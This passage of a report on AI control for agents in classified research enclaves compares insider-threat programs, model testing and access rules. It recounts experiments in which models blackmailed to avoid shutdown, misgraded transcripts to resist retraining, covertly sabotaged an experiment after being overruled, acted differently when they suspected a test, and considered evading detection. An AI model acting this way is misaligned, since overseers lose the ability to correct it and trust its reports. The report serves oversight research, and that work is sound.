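# AI control for agents in high-security research computing enclaves

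## Secure research enclaves, AI agents and the idea of AI control

A high-security research enclave is a bounded set of computers, data and people under stricter security rules than their surroundings. Governments run enclaves for nuclear weapons research and military work, and the leading AI companies guard the clusters where they develop new models. Many of these places now use AI models, at first as chat assistants and increasingly as agents. An agent is an AI model that is given tools, access and a task, and acts with little step-by-step human direction.

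Researchers in AI control, a young branch of AI safety, study how to oversee such agents when they may be misaligned, meaning that they may pursue goals their developers or operators did not intend. Security officers have worked on a similar problem with people for decades, and enclaves use many of their solutions, such as background checks, locked rooms, logs and rules about who may see what. These solutions may not carry over to agents as easily as they seem to, because several of them restrict the people overseeing an agent as much as the agent itself.

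This report uses several terms from institutional security. A clearance is an official finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a given level. Need-to-know is the further rule that cleared people see only the information their duties require. A compartment is a body of information open only to people who have been formally admitted to it, whatever their clearance level. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between an enclave and less protected systems. An insider-threat program is an institution's organised effort to deter, detect and respond to harm by people with authorised access.

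### Three kinds of enclave

The best-documented enclaves are classified supercomputers, and the best-known of these is Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Venado began in 2024 as a machine for open science and moved to a classified network in 2025. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three weapons laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear arsenal. Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which describes a January 2026 visit. Some nuclear data there are so sensitive that staff keep them on physical media and off any accessible network.

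*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual layout of large machines of this sort, which has four zones. A researcher logs in at the access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks, and submits a job to a scheduler, a program in the management zone that decides which jobs run where and when. The job runs in the high-performance computing zone, on anything from a few to tens of thousands of linked computers. Its input and output are stored in the data storage zone, which often serves several research groups, each with a need to know different parts of the data.

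The management zone also holds the configuration of the whole machine and the logs from every part of it. Ordinary users have no direct access there, and administrators go through extra security controls to reach it. This helps oversight because an agent with an ordinary user's rights has no direct access to the records of its own conduct. NIST's guidance, by Guo and colleagues, is a conceptual guide rather than a checklist, and it does not bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for them adopt it. But staff from Los Alamos and Sandia helped write it, so it probably describes machines like Venado fairly well.

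An enclave can span many sites. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, that will connect its laboratories, plants and other sites. It is the first cloud authorised across the whole enterprise to process Secret/Restricted Data, which covers secret information about nuclear weapons. NNSA intends it to support the agency's share of the Genesis Mission, the federal programme to speed up science with AI.

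Defence networks are another kind of enclave. The US Defense Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 covers the most sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Networks above that are usually labelled Level 7. An Impact Level is a standard that many separate systems can meet. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reports that AI models now run at Levels 6 and 7, a step the department took alongside agreements with AI companies in 2026. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, has passed 1.3 million users.

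Less is public about the guarded research clusters of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, than about other kinds of enclave. Above all, these firms protect their models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts unreleased weights and training data among the most valuable targets for foreign intruders, and notes that OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems. In a company cluster, unlike on Venado, an agent may be running on the same weights that the cluster exists to protect.

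Partnerships between companies and laboratories bring these kinds of enclave into contact. CSIS points out that classified nuclear weapons systems remain on air-gapped networks, while the training pipelines, data staging areas and collaboration tools around them are often in less restricted spaces.

### What AI does there now

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives accompanied by armed security carried the weights of the reasoning model o3 into Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, Vox reported. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August o3 was running on the classified Venado supercomputer for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. The laboratory named plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats as research subjects, and NNSA's acting head mentioned analysing diagnostic data, optimising experimental designs and improving how facilities run.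 In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in the nuclear security work, with advice on AI safety from company researchers who hold clearances.

Los Alamos listed the model's purposes but did not say how far it acts on its own. The most direct public evidence comes from Vox, which reported that staff use the model from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT. Officials would not let the reporter try it, so this description relies on users' own accounts. Demand was heavy, and Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, said he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

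Terrier, a second system on the Los Alamos classified network, is clearly a chat assistant. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes how it lets weapons researchers ask questions about more than two million documents, some from the 1940s, and replies with results from those documents. One difficulty for its developers was ensuring that each user had the clearance and need-to-know for the files it returned.

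A person reads a chat assistant's output before acting on it, while an agent's output can take effect without review. If Terrier returns the wrong report, a scientist reads it and may notice the mistake. An agent's output is already an edited file or a job on the machine, perhaps before anyone has read it. The same model can fill either role. A model like o3 becomes an agent once someone connects it to a scheduler and a file system and lets it continue from one step to the next.

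The weapons laboratories have built and published agents of this sort. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) presents MADA, a system built by a Livermore-led team with members from Sandia and Los Alamos. A scientist states an objective, the variables to explore and the limits to respect in ordinary language. One agent builds the mesh, the grid on which a simulation runs. A second proposes a batch of designs, and a third submits the simulations to the supercomputer and gathers the results. The second agent then ranks the results and proposes the next batch, and this repeats until the user stops it or the results settle. In the largest trial, MADA managed 1,800 simulation runs on Tuolumne, a Livermore supercomputer, for a problem from fusion research.

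Menon and colleagues call the campaign autonomous and also stress that MADA allows an expert in the loop. These descriptions are compatible because experts can set the goals, review intermediate results and judge the proposed designs, while the agents suggest what to try and launch the jobs. By July 2026, Livermore was offering MADA to users as a platform for building their own agents, according to the lab's *MADA Setup Reference Card* (LLNL, 2026).

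Los Alamos National Laboratory has a counterpart, URSA, whose agents propose hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. The laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) lists closer human guidance and better error handling as future work, and calls better error handling crucial for high-stakes settings. This suggests that the agents' ability to act is somewhat ahead of the means to supervise them.

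Livermore's computing centre is preparing for AI agents to be ordinary users of its machines. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), a slide deck for an external review, lists what the centre's users want, including "metadata services that my agents can query to find approved datasets and models". To provide this, the centre plans a searchable catalogue of file names, attributes and tags, covering more than 1.5 exabytes of storage and tens of billions of files, with descriptive cards for models, agents and data. The centre also hosts an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) in all its zones, including the classified one. Westlund describes the agent catalogue as a need, which is evidence of where the centre is heading but not that agents already search classified files.

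Official announcements suggest the same but do not confirm it. In June NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its laboratories designed with AI and two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan. NNSA said that the vehicle cost a fifteenth as much as it would have with traditional manufacturing and that human judgment stayed "firmly at the center", but did not say which decisions the AI made. In July NNSA (2026) announced processors for two new Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, that will support agents as well as conventional simulation, with full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028. According to Vox, one of the two is for weapons research.

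Pistillo and colleagues report that defence personnel can already create agents through GenAI.mil, and that these agents are authorised to operate at Impact Level 5, one level below classified work. So the public evidence shows chat assistants on classified networks, agents on sensitive but unclassified networks and on the laboratories' research machines, and hardware for many more agents on order. Classified practice could well be further along without outsiders knowing.

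### Misalignment and AI control

Pistillo and colleagues define misalignment as a situation in which a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or the organisation using it intended. An agent that corrupts a table of material properties because it misread a unit has made an error, but one that alters the table to get a better score on its task, when its operators wanted an accurate table, is misaligned. In cases of misuse, the model does as its user asks, and the problem lies with the user. A large part of the difficulty in detecting misalignment is that all three can look identical from the outside.

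The evidence that models can behave in this way comes mostly from experiments. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, tried to copy out their own weights and deliberately misled their overseers. They add that conduct in adversarial tests does not necessarily predict conduct in deployment. A security officer therefore cannot rely on laboratory results alone, good or bad, to establish whether the model on Venado is safe.

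Alignment research tries to prevent misalignment by giving models the right goals. AI control is oversight meant to keep an agent's work safe even if the agent is misaligned and nobody has noticed. Banks have long overseen their staff in a similar way, with a manager who counts the till every evening and does not have to know whether a particular cashier is honest.

AI control researchers call a model untrusted if it is capable enough that its overseers cannot rule out hidden misalignment, and trusted if they judge it too weak, or too well understood, to undermine oversight deliberately. This classification is separate from security authorisation. The o3 model on Venado is an approved model, meaning that the security authorities have authorised it to run there, but this does not establish whether it is trusted in the control sense. The most useful agents will tend to be untrusted, because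 the capability that makes them useful also makes hidden misalignment a concern.

Control has three main measures. One is monitoring, in which a person or a program, sometimes a trusted model, reviews the agent's actions as it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. If the work can tolerate delay, the monitor can hold an action until it has checked it. Otherwise it follows the actions as they happen and reports afterwards. Because nearly all actions are innocent, a monitor that flags everything unusual will overwhelm staff with false alarms, but flagging less means missing more real problems. On a machine with NIST's layout, the natural place for a monitor is the management zone, which already collects the logs.

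Limits on what an untrusted model may do help even when nobody is monitoring it. Operators can give an agent read-only access to files it has no reason to change, keep it away from data its task does not require, reserve delicate steps for a person or a trusted model, and require approval for irreversible actions. These limits also make the agent less useful. If a scientist had needed to approve each of MADA's 1,800 runs, there would have been little point in using MADA. Operators who want results will therefore always have a reason to loosen the limits that seems sensible at the time.

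In an audit of finished work, auditors examine all or a sample of what the agent produced, such as code, simulation results or a report. They have more time than a monitor, so they can rerun a calculation, compare this month's version of a program with last month's, or look for a pattern across hundreds of small changes that each seemed harmless. But an audit helps only if the harm can still be repaired. An auditor who finds a faulty change in simulation code can remove it and repeat the affected runs. If secret data left the enclave three weeks ago, the auditor can only assess the damage.

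### The four assumptions

These measures rest on four assumptions, and security arrangements inside an enclave can support or weaken each of them.

1. The agent may act against its operators. This is a stance to adopt more than a fact to verify, and overseers plan on it whether or not it is true of the agent in front of them. An institution that files its agents under ordinary software, which fails only by accident, has not adopted it.
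2. Overseers can see what the agent does. The records have to be complete, somebody has to have permission to read them, and that person has to understand them.
3. Overseers do not share the agent's faults. The danger is greatest when the monitor is itself a model, since a close relative of the agent may have the same blind spots or the same unintended goal. People are not exempt. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary of its work has borrowed the agent's view of it.
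4. Overseers can act before harm is irreversible. They need enough warning, the authority to stop the agent, and a way of stopping it that works.

Supercomputers make the second and fourth of these difficult, even before secrecy rules apply. Guo and colleagues observe that operators devote most of a machine's resources to performance and few to security tools, and that the hardware's speed, novelty and complexity can make suspicious activity hard to detect. Users' data often have no backup by default, and the storage is so large that restoring files, or taking a full copy for investigators, may be infeasible. An agent could therefore do permanent damage without leaking any secrets if it deleted or corrupted the wrong directory, which could happen as easily by mistake as by design.

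### A hypothetical cluster with 40 agents

Suppose a laboratory keeps its simulation code on an air-gapped cluster, and 40 AI agents maintain it. The agents run on an approved model that is untrusted in the control sense. They read code, repair faults, update old routines, start test runs and compare the results with earlier ones. The cluster holds two compartments, A and B. Some reviewers are cleared for A and others for B, but few are cleared for both.

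Each agent takes 5,000 actions a day, where an action is a single step such as opening a file, changing a line or submitting a job. That is about one action every 17 seconds around the clock, which is fast but plausible for software. Together the agents take 200,000 actions a day. If a person needed 30 seconds to read and judge each one, reviewing them all would take almost 1,700 hours a day, or about 208 people working eight-hour shifts. No laboratory would hire that many reviewers, so most actions will go ahead without a person reading them.

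Suppose an agent revises a routine in compartment A whose output feeds a program in compartment B, and the results in B shift slightly. A reviewer in A can read the revision, which looks like tidy maintenance, while a reviewer in B can see the shift but has no right to open the file that caused it. The agent may or may not have made an honest mistake. Only the few people with access to both compartments can compare the revision with the shift, and they would have to find them among 200,000 actions from that day alone.

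## Insider-threat programs: vetting, monitoring and deterrence

Finding one harmful change among 200,000 actions is a new problem for AI control, but security officers have long had to find rare harmful acts in the ordinary work of thousands of cleared people. In the US government, insider-threat programs do this. A laboratory that brings in agents will probably make its insider-threat office responsible for them, or at least borrow that office's methods, but some of those methods work only because the insider is human.

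### The rules and whom they cover

Federal insider-threat programs grew out of the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010, when Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent the website a large number of classified files. President Obama responded in 2011 with *Executive Order 13587*, which requires every agency that operates or uses classified networks to name a senior official for safeguarding information, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess itself each year. The order also set up an Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write minimum standards that bind the whole executive branch. *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* lists the five priorities an interagency committee chose in 2012: removable media, anonymity on networks, insider-threat programs, access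 control and auditing.

The minimum standards followed in November 2012. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) sorts the 26 standards into six groups: the senior official, the program's staff, training for employees, access to records, monitoring of networks, and analysis and response. The task force has assessed more than 97 departments and agencies against the standards.

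Contractors have a parallel rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect in February 2021. Boston College's *Insider Threats Program* describes it as consistent with the 2011 order. Each contractor appoints a senior official who, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, "will establish and execute an insider threat program". Cleared employees must report events that point to an insider threat, according to eCFR's *Reporting requirements*. The rule applies to an AI company once it handles classified information under a contract. A cluster where the same company trains its next model will usually hold no classified information, so any insider-threat program there is voluntary.

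The texts differ in how easily they apply to an agent. The 2011 order refers to "all users of classified computer networks". The Obama administration's *Memorandum on the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) refers to "actions by employees who may represent a threat to national security". The task force's guide defines a user as an individual or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", which describes an agent rather well. Pistillo and colleagues, in their June 2026 memorandum for Apollo Research, point out that most of the existing frameworks refer to "a person" or to "personnel", and they call misaligned AI models a coverage gap. The wording supports their point, though the gap is uneven. A security office could already record an agent's activity under the guide's definition of a user, but it could not put the agent through a background investigation.

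### Records, monitoring and referral

A mature program is centred on a hub, an office where analysts combine records that the rest of the institution keeps separate. Suppose a physicist downloads an unusual number of files. The network log cannot show whether this is theft or a new assignment. Personnel records might show a transfer the week before, which would explain the downloads, or a disciplinary hearing and a resignation letter, which would make them more worrying. The guide lists performance reviews, travel vouchers, payroll garnishments and outside employment among the useful personnel records. A hub can also use records from outside the agency, including border crossings, credit reports and arrests.

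Most of the financial, travel and personnel records that insider-threat programs use would be empty for an AI agent, which has no debts, takes no trips and has no grievances about promotion. The government has no official list of substitutes for these records, but some are fairly obvious.

| Record on a person | Nearest counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Job description and current assignment | The agent's task, instructions and permissions, and the name of whoever set them |
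| Disciplinary file and performance reviews | Earlier control incidents (significant uninstructed actions that breached an operator's limits) involving the same model, at any site |
| Employment history | The model's version, its training history and its developer's test results |
| Foreign travel and contacts | The route by which the model's weights and updates reached the enclave |
| Credit reports and bankruptcies | None |

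The history of incidents is probably the most valuable of these. Some agencies already exchange insider-threat data about each other's former employees, and the case for sharing is stronger with models. A person may behave differently in a new job, but a fault that Livermore finds in a model is direct evidence about an identical copy at Los Alamos.

The hub's main technical source is user activity monitoring, which the guide, quoting a government directive, defines as the ability to record "the actions and activities of an individual, at any time, on any device". It must capture far more than an ordinary audit log, including keystrokes, screen images, copies of files and the full content of applications such as email, and raise an alert when activity matches a trigger that analysts have set. Keystrokes and screen images reveal little about an agent that calls programs directly, so the equivalent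 is a full record of the instructions it received, the tools it used and the text it produced leading up to each action. All of this passes through software that the institution runs, so an agent should be easier to record than a person, who can also talk to someone face to face or photograph a screen. This makes the second assumption of AI control, that overseers can see what the agent does, easier to meet.

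Triggers designed for people work less well for agents. One government list of events worth auditing includes privileged access after hours, but agents don't keep working hours. Attribution is a more serious problem. If an agent uses a scientist's account to copy files at three in the morning, the alarm will point to the scientist, and analysts may spend a week going through the scientist's bank records even though the agent copied the files. Reducing anonymity was one of the 2012 priorities, and for agents it would mean giving each one its own identity, linked to the person responsible for it.

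The guide also advises keeping the monitoring plan secret, particularly from the IT staff who install the software, because many of them have wide access. This advice is sound for agents too, because an agent that maintains an enclave's systems is a privileged user and should not be able to read the list of alarm triggers. But the IT staff often include the people who know how an agent normally behaves, and they cannot correct a badly chosen trigger if they are not allowed to see it.

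Some enclaves may use AI to monitor insiders. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026) examines this approach for nuclear facilities. It finds benefits in monitoring around the clock and detecting patterns that people miss, and risks that include a larger attack surface. When the insider is also an AI model, another risk is that the monitor and the agent share a fault.

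In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade transcripts in which a Claude model, made by the AI company Anthropic, had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct grade was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this grade to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 16.7%. Defining the grades more strictly reduced the first figure to 6.7%, but largely because the model stopped giving usable grades. Models from other companies had error rates between about 1% and 14%, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers had picked transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to care about. An enclave that uses one model to monitor another cannot assume that the monitor will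 report conduct it approves of.

When an alert looks serious, analysts check it and may open a preliminary inquiry. Beyond a set threshold they refer the case to investigators, often the FBI, and they pass lesser matters to the personnel office, the inspector general or an employee assistance program. They must respect the employee's privacy and the legal protections for whistleblowers. An agent has no such rights, so its overseers can immediately read everything it has written, with some care for the human users whose data are in the same logs. But the hub has nowhere to send an agent's case, because the FBI investigates people. The model's developer is best placed to find out what went wrong, but most of its staff have no clearance to read the logs. The cleared OpenAI researchers who advise on the work at Los Alamos are one possible solution, if their role extends to incidents.

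### Vetting a person and testing a model

The security clearance is the first line of defence, and monitoring is the second. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and criminal record, and investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 national guidelines, which cover subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, financial trouble, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. No single fact decides most cases, but the adjudicator has to resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Agencies used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, they are moving to continuous vetting, in which automated checks flag an arrest or a bankruptcy soon after it happens.

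Only a few of the 13 guidelines are very relevant to an agent. These are the guidelines on handling protected information and using information technology, and the part of the personal conduct guideline that deals with honesty. The foreign influence guideline is loosely related to the question of who could have tampered with the model's training. Pistillo and colleagues recommend replacing the investigation with adversarial testing under conditions that match the model's intended use. They also want the government to define in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model from access.

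Testers can vet a model far more extensively than a human applicant, because they can copy it, put every copy in the same situation and repeat the test thousands of times. If a model gets through *n* independent trials without misbehaving, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*, so 30,000 clean trials would support a rate under 1 in 10,000. In the hypothetical cluster described earlier, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean an average of one failure every five days if the 40 agents each finished 50 tasks a day.

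The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves in a trial as it would at work, which one well-known test gives reason to doubt. In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Of the 16 models tested, from several developers, most blackmailed the executive at least some of the time, and VentureBeat reported rates of 65% to 96% for leading models. Other versions tested whether models would leak confidential documents, including defence blueprints. Anthropic stressed that it had deliberately limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025), so the rates show what a model might do when it has few options but give little indication of how often agents face such situations.

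heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on this evaluation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations unlike those in its training it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. They warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Teaching the reasons for good conduct worked better. A small set of conversations in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas improved its test score as much as a set 28 times larger that copied the test, and the benefit was more likely to carry over to new situations.

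A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In one variation of the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. If a model suspected a test in nine out of ten runs, an evaluator who did not separate the two groups would report a rate of about 11%, a fifth of the rate for situations the model takes to be real. These figures show only a correlation, since the runs that looked real to the model may have differed in other ways. A later experiment provides stronger evidence. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, as Lynch and colleagues report. Interfering with a model's internals could also disturb its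 behaviour in other ways, but the 0% rate depended at least partly on the model's internal state during the test.

The summer 2026 tests used new scenarios and had mixed results. In one, a model working as a research agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did, although most of them sometimes intervened without permission and told the team. Suspicion of being tested made little visible difference in this scenario, as Gemini sabotaged the work covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. The results cannot be used to rank developers, because the researchers were looking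 for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models. Twenty runs are also limited evidence of good behavior, since a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

Testing a model can serve some of the purposes of vetting. If a model sabotages research in a realistic trial, that is good reason to refuse it access, much as a forged questionnaire is good reason to refuse a person clearance. A clean result is weaker evidence, and it becomes weaker still as models get better at recognising tests. AI control relies less on vetting than a security office does, because it assumes that vetting may have let through an untrustworthy model. People in these institutions are used to treating a clearance as proof that someone belongs inside, and they could easily make the mistake of treating a model's certificate of good test results the same way.

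### Deterrence and the escalation channel

Much of an insider-threat program's effect comes from employees knowing about it. Cleared employees sign agreements acknowledging that their network activity could be used against them in a criminal case, and a banner repeats this warning when they log in. Most people who might be tempted never try. An agent cannot go to prison, and it has no career or family to lose. The agreements still have some value because the people who configure agents sign them, but they cannot deter an agent from acting on a goal its operators never intended.

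The experiments suggest that using the threat of shutdown or retraining in place of punishment could backfire, because a model trying to prevent those outcomes has a reason to hide its behavior. Impending replacement was one of the pressures that led models to blackmail in 2025, and the models that graded transcripts falsely in 2026 often did so because they expected an accurate grade to change future models in ways they opposed.

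In the widely used "critical pathway" account of insider threats, a person with certain vulnerabilities meets a stress such as a demotion, begins to behave worryingly, and gets a clumsy response from the organisation that makes things worse. The remedy is to offer a way out early. *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Francesca Gomez, 2025) applied this idea to AI agents, using Anthropic's blackmail scenario with 10 models and 66,600 samples. Without any countermeasure, the models resorted to blackmail in 38.73% of cases on average. The rate fell to 1.21% when they could report concerns through a channel outside the chain of command that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Adding emailed bulletins about compliance reduced it to 0.85%.

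This is a large effect for a measure that needs so few resources, and an enclave could copy it, since agencies already have inspectors general and staff assistance programs. But the study measured what models do when they are promised a hearing, and it provides less evidence about what they do when the hearing goes against them. In the 2026 sabotage scenario, Gemini had already objected twice, and the project lead had heard the objection, rejected it and restricted the model's right to post. In another scenario from the same study, a Claude model took a safety concern to the company's leadership and at first accepted their decision, but later it suspected a cover-up and helped an employee take the matter outside the company. An escalation channel also needs an independent reviewer, who may be hard to find in a compartmented project. The reviewer needs access to the project, and the people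 with access may all report to the manager whose decision the agent is questioning.

Two models in Gomez's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, used the compromising information as leverage even without a goal conflict or a threat to their autonomy. Relieving pressure can help less when there is no pressure, although the escalation channel ended the coercion in these cases too.

### The record with human insiders

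The government has been less successful in dealing with human insiders than Pistillo and colleagues suggest when they urge it to deal with AI insiders as it "has successfully done" with human ones.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and continued until his arrest in 1994. He passed polygraph examinations while living far beyond his government salary, and colleagues missed or explained away the warning signs. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, credits his capture to financial investigation, reports from sources and cooperation between agencies. Robert Hanssen, who worked in the FBI's own counterintelligence division, spied for Moscow over more than two decades. Routine monitoring did not expose him either, and the FBI identified him with evidence from a Russian source.

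The kinds of evidence that caught these two men are mostly unavailable for agents. An agent pursuing an unintended goal spends no unexplained money, and unless a foreign service has tampered with it, it has no foreign handler whose files could expose it. Overseers therefore have to rely on monitoring, which failed in Hanssen's case, and on inspection.

Both men worked in offices, long before the 2011 order. The theft of the CIA's hacking tools is a closer case for a research enclave, because it happened on a network where engineers wrote software. An internal CIA task force reported in October 2017 that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data from that network in the spring of 2016. The network had no user activity monitoring and weak server auditing, so the agency learned of the theft only in March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced it had the files. The task force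 added that the CIA might still not have known if the thief had quietly given the material to a foreign state. Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee, in June 2018, as SecurityWeek reported, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

According to the task force, users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable media, old data stayed available indefinitely and most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented. Controlling removable media and reducing anonymity had been among the government's five priorities since 2012, but more than three years later the CIA had done neither on one of its most sensitive networks. This happened because the unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them. Research groups are under the same pressure, and they are likely to get agents first. The CIA's insider-threat program met a national standard on paper but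 did not cover the laboratory network, and an agent on a network like that would leave hardly any record for AI control to work with.

In their *Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan found the same habits in many other institutions and drew ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites and elsewhere. Organisations assume serious insider problems happen to somebody else. They trust background checks too much, misread red flags and assume staff follow the security rules. They also tend to plan for a lone insider and rule out a conspiracy, although two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

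### How far the comparison holds

In the Apollo memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues define insider risk by two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends harm. AI models on classified networks have authorised access, and research has shown that models are capable of such actions, at least in tests. The memorandum's central conclusion is that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

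This is reasonable as a statement about consequences. A leaked weapons design does the same damage whether a person or a model leaked it, and leaving intent out of the definition avoids a long argument about whether a model can intend anything. It also helps get the attention of officials who already have budgets and legal authority for insider threats. But an insider-threat program must also predict, notice and discourage harmful acts, and those tasks are different for models than for people.

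The clearest difference is that copies of a model share their faults. Suppose that each of 40 employees independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. There is about a 4% chance that at least one is disloyal, and a negligible chance that all 40 are. Now suppose that 40 agents run on one model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a hidden unintended goal. The expected number of bad insiders is still 0.04, but there is a 99.9% chance that none of the agents has the goal and a 0.1% chance that all 40 do. Human programs depend heavily on colleagues who notice and report odd behavior, which works because most colleagues are loyal. If all 40 agents had the hidden goal, there would be no loyal colleague among them. They would not need to conspire, as Bunn and Sagan's insiders did, because each copy could arrive at the same idea by itself. The copies may not all misbehave on the same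 day, since a shared fault may show only in particular circumstances, but one agent's approval of another's work is still not an independent check.

The memorandum's recommendations reflect some of these differences. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, continuous monitoring that can block an action, and control measures that would hold even if a model got past both. They do not suggest looking for a model's grievances or warning it of prosecution. Their proposal is close to AI control under the name of insider risk. The best use of the comparison may be to express the first assumption, that the agent may act against its operators, in language security officers already use.

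### A counterintelligence officer for AI

Graves makes the comparison more practical by applying counterintelligence only to AI systems that have trusted access, some discretion and influence over what the institution believes, and whose workings are hard to inspect. This leaves out most AI failures, since she treats invented answers as an accuracy problem and break-ins by outsiders as a cybersecurity problem. She gives the example of Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while running the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6. Philby was dangerous both because he passed on secrets and because he worked where MI6 decided what its information meant.

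An agent in a research enclave could skew research without any files leaving the building. In MADA, the Livermore-led design system, one agent ranks the results of a batch of simulations and chooses the next batch. If it consistently overlooked one family of designs, the scientists might never find out that those designs existed, and ordinary user activity monitoring would record nothing unusual.

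Graves wants each agency, not the vendor, to employ an officer to oversee its AI agents. The officer would have a clearance, a background in counterintelligence and enough technical knowledge to understand a model auditor's findings. Day to day, the officer would review which agents had accessed which datasets, which products they had contributed to, and whether they behaved differently when the stakes were high. The officer would also re-examine models periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff, and whenever the threat, the training process or the mission changed. Any damage assessment has to start with which of the agency's conclusions depended on the unreliable agent's work, and the officer would already have that information.

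For this officer, the great advantage of investigating an AI model rather than a human suspect is that some of its thinking can be read directly. Anthropic has developed a technique that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Graves reports that in safety tests it indicated that two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, suspected they were being tested more often than their written answers revealed. In one case Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the translation showed it considering how to avoid detection. Graves concedes that the method is partial and does not solve the problem of understanding models. Even so, it addresses the weakness that Ames exploited in the polygraph, which depends on what the subject chooses to show. She argues that an institution that can look inside a model and decides not to will find that choice hard to defend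 later. Acquiring that ability is difficult, because inspection requires access to the weights, suitable tools and people who can use them, and on an air-gapped network all three have to be inside.

The proposal is untested, and her own examples count against relying on it too heavily, since Hanssen and Philby were counterintelligence officers. One person who can see every agent's work across an institution is a tempting target for a foreign service, and would need the kind of access that secure institutions are designed not to give anybody.

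## Access rules and need-to-know compartments

To see every agent's work, an officer would need a way around the access rules that secure institutions impose on their own staff. In a paper office, these rules set who may open which safe. On a computer, the operating system enforces them whenever a program tries to open a file. Engineers call this mandatory access control because neither the user nor the file's owner can waive the rules. The US military began developing it in the 1970s for computers that might be running some hostile software, so it suits AI agents better than most parts of an insider-threat program do.

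### Labels and the two rules

In the early 1970s, the Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share computers, but no computer on the market could keep them apart. It had to run separate machines for separate jobs, or clear every user to the highest level of anything stored on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's view that a better design might cut the cost of running these computers by 20 to 40 percent.

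The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, every attempt must go through it, and it must be small enough for engineers to test completely.

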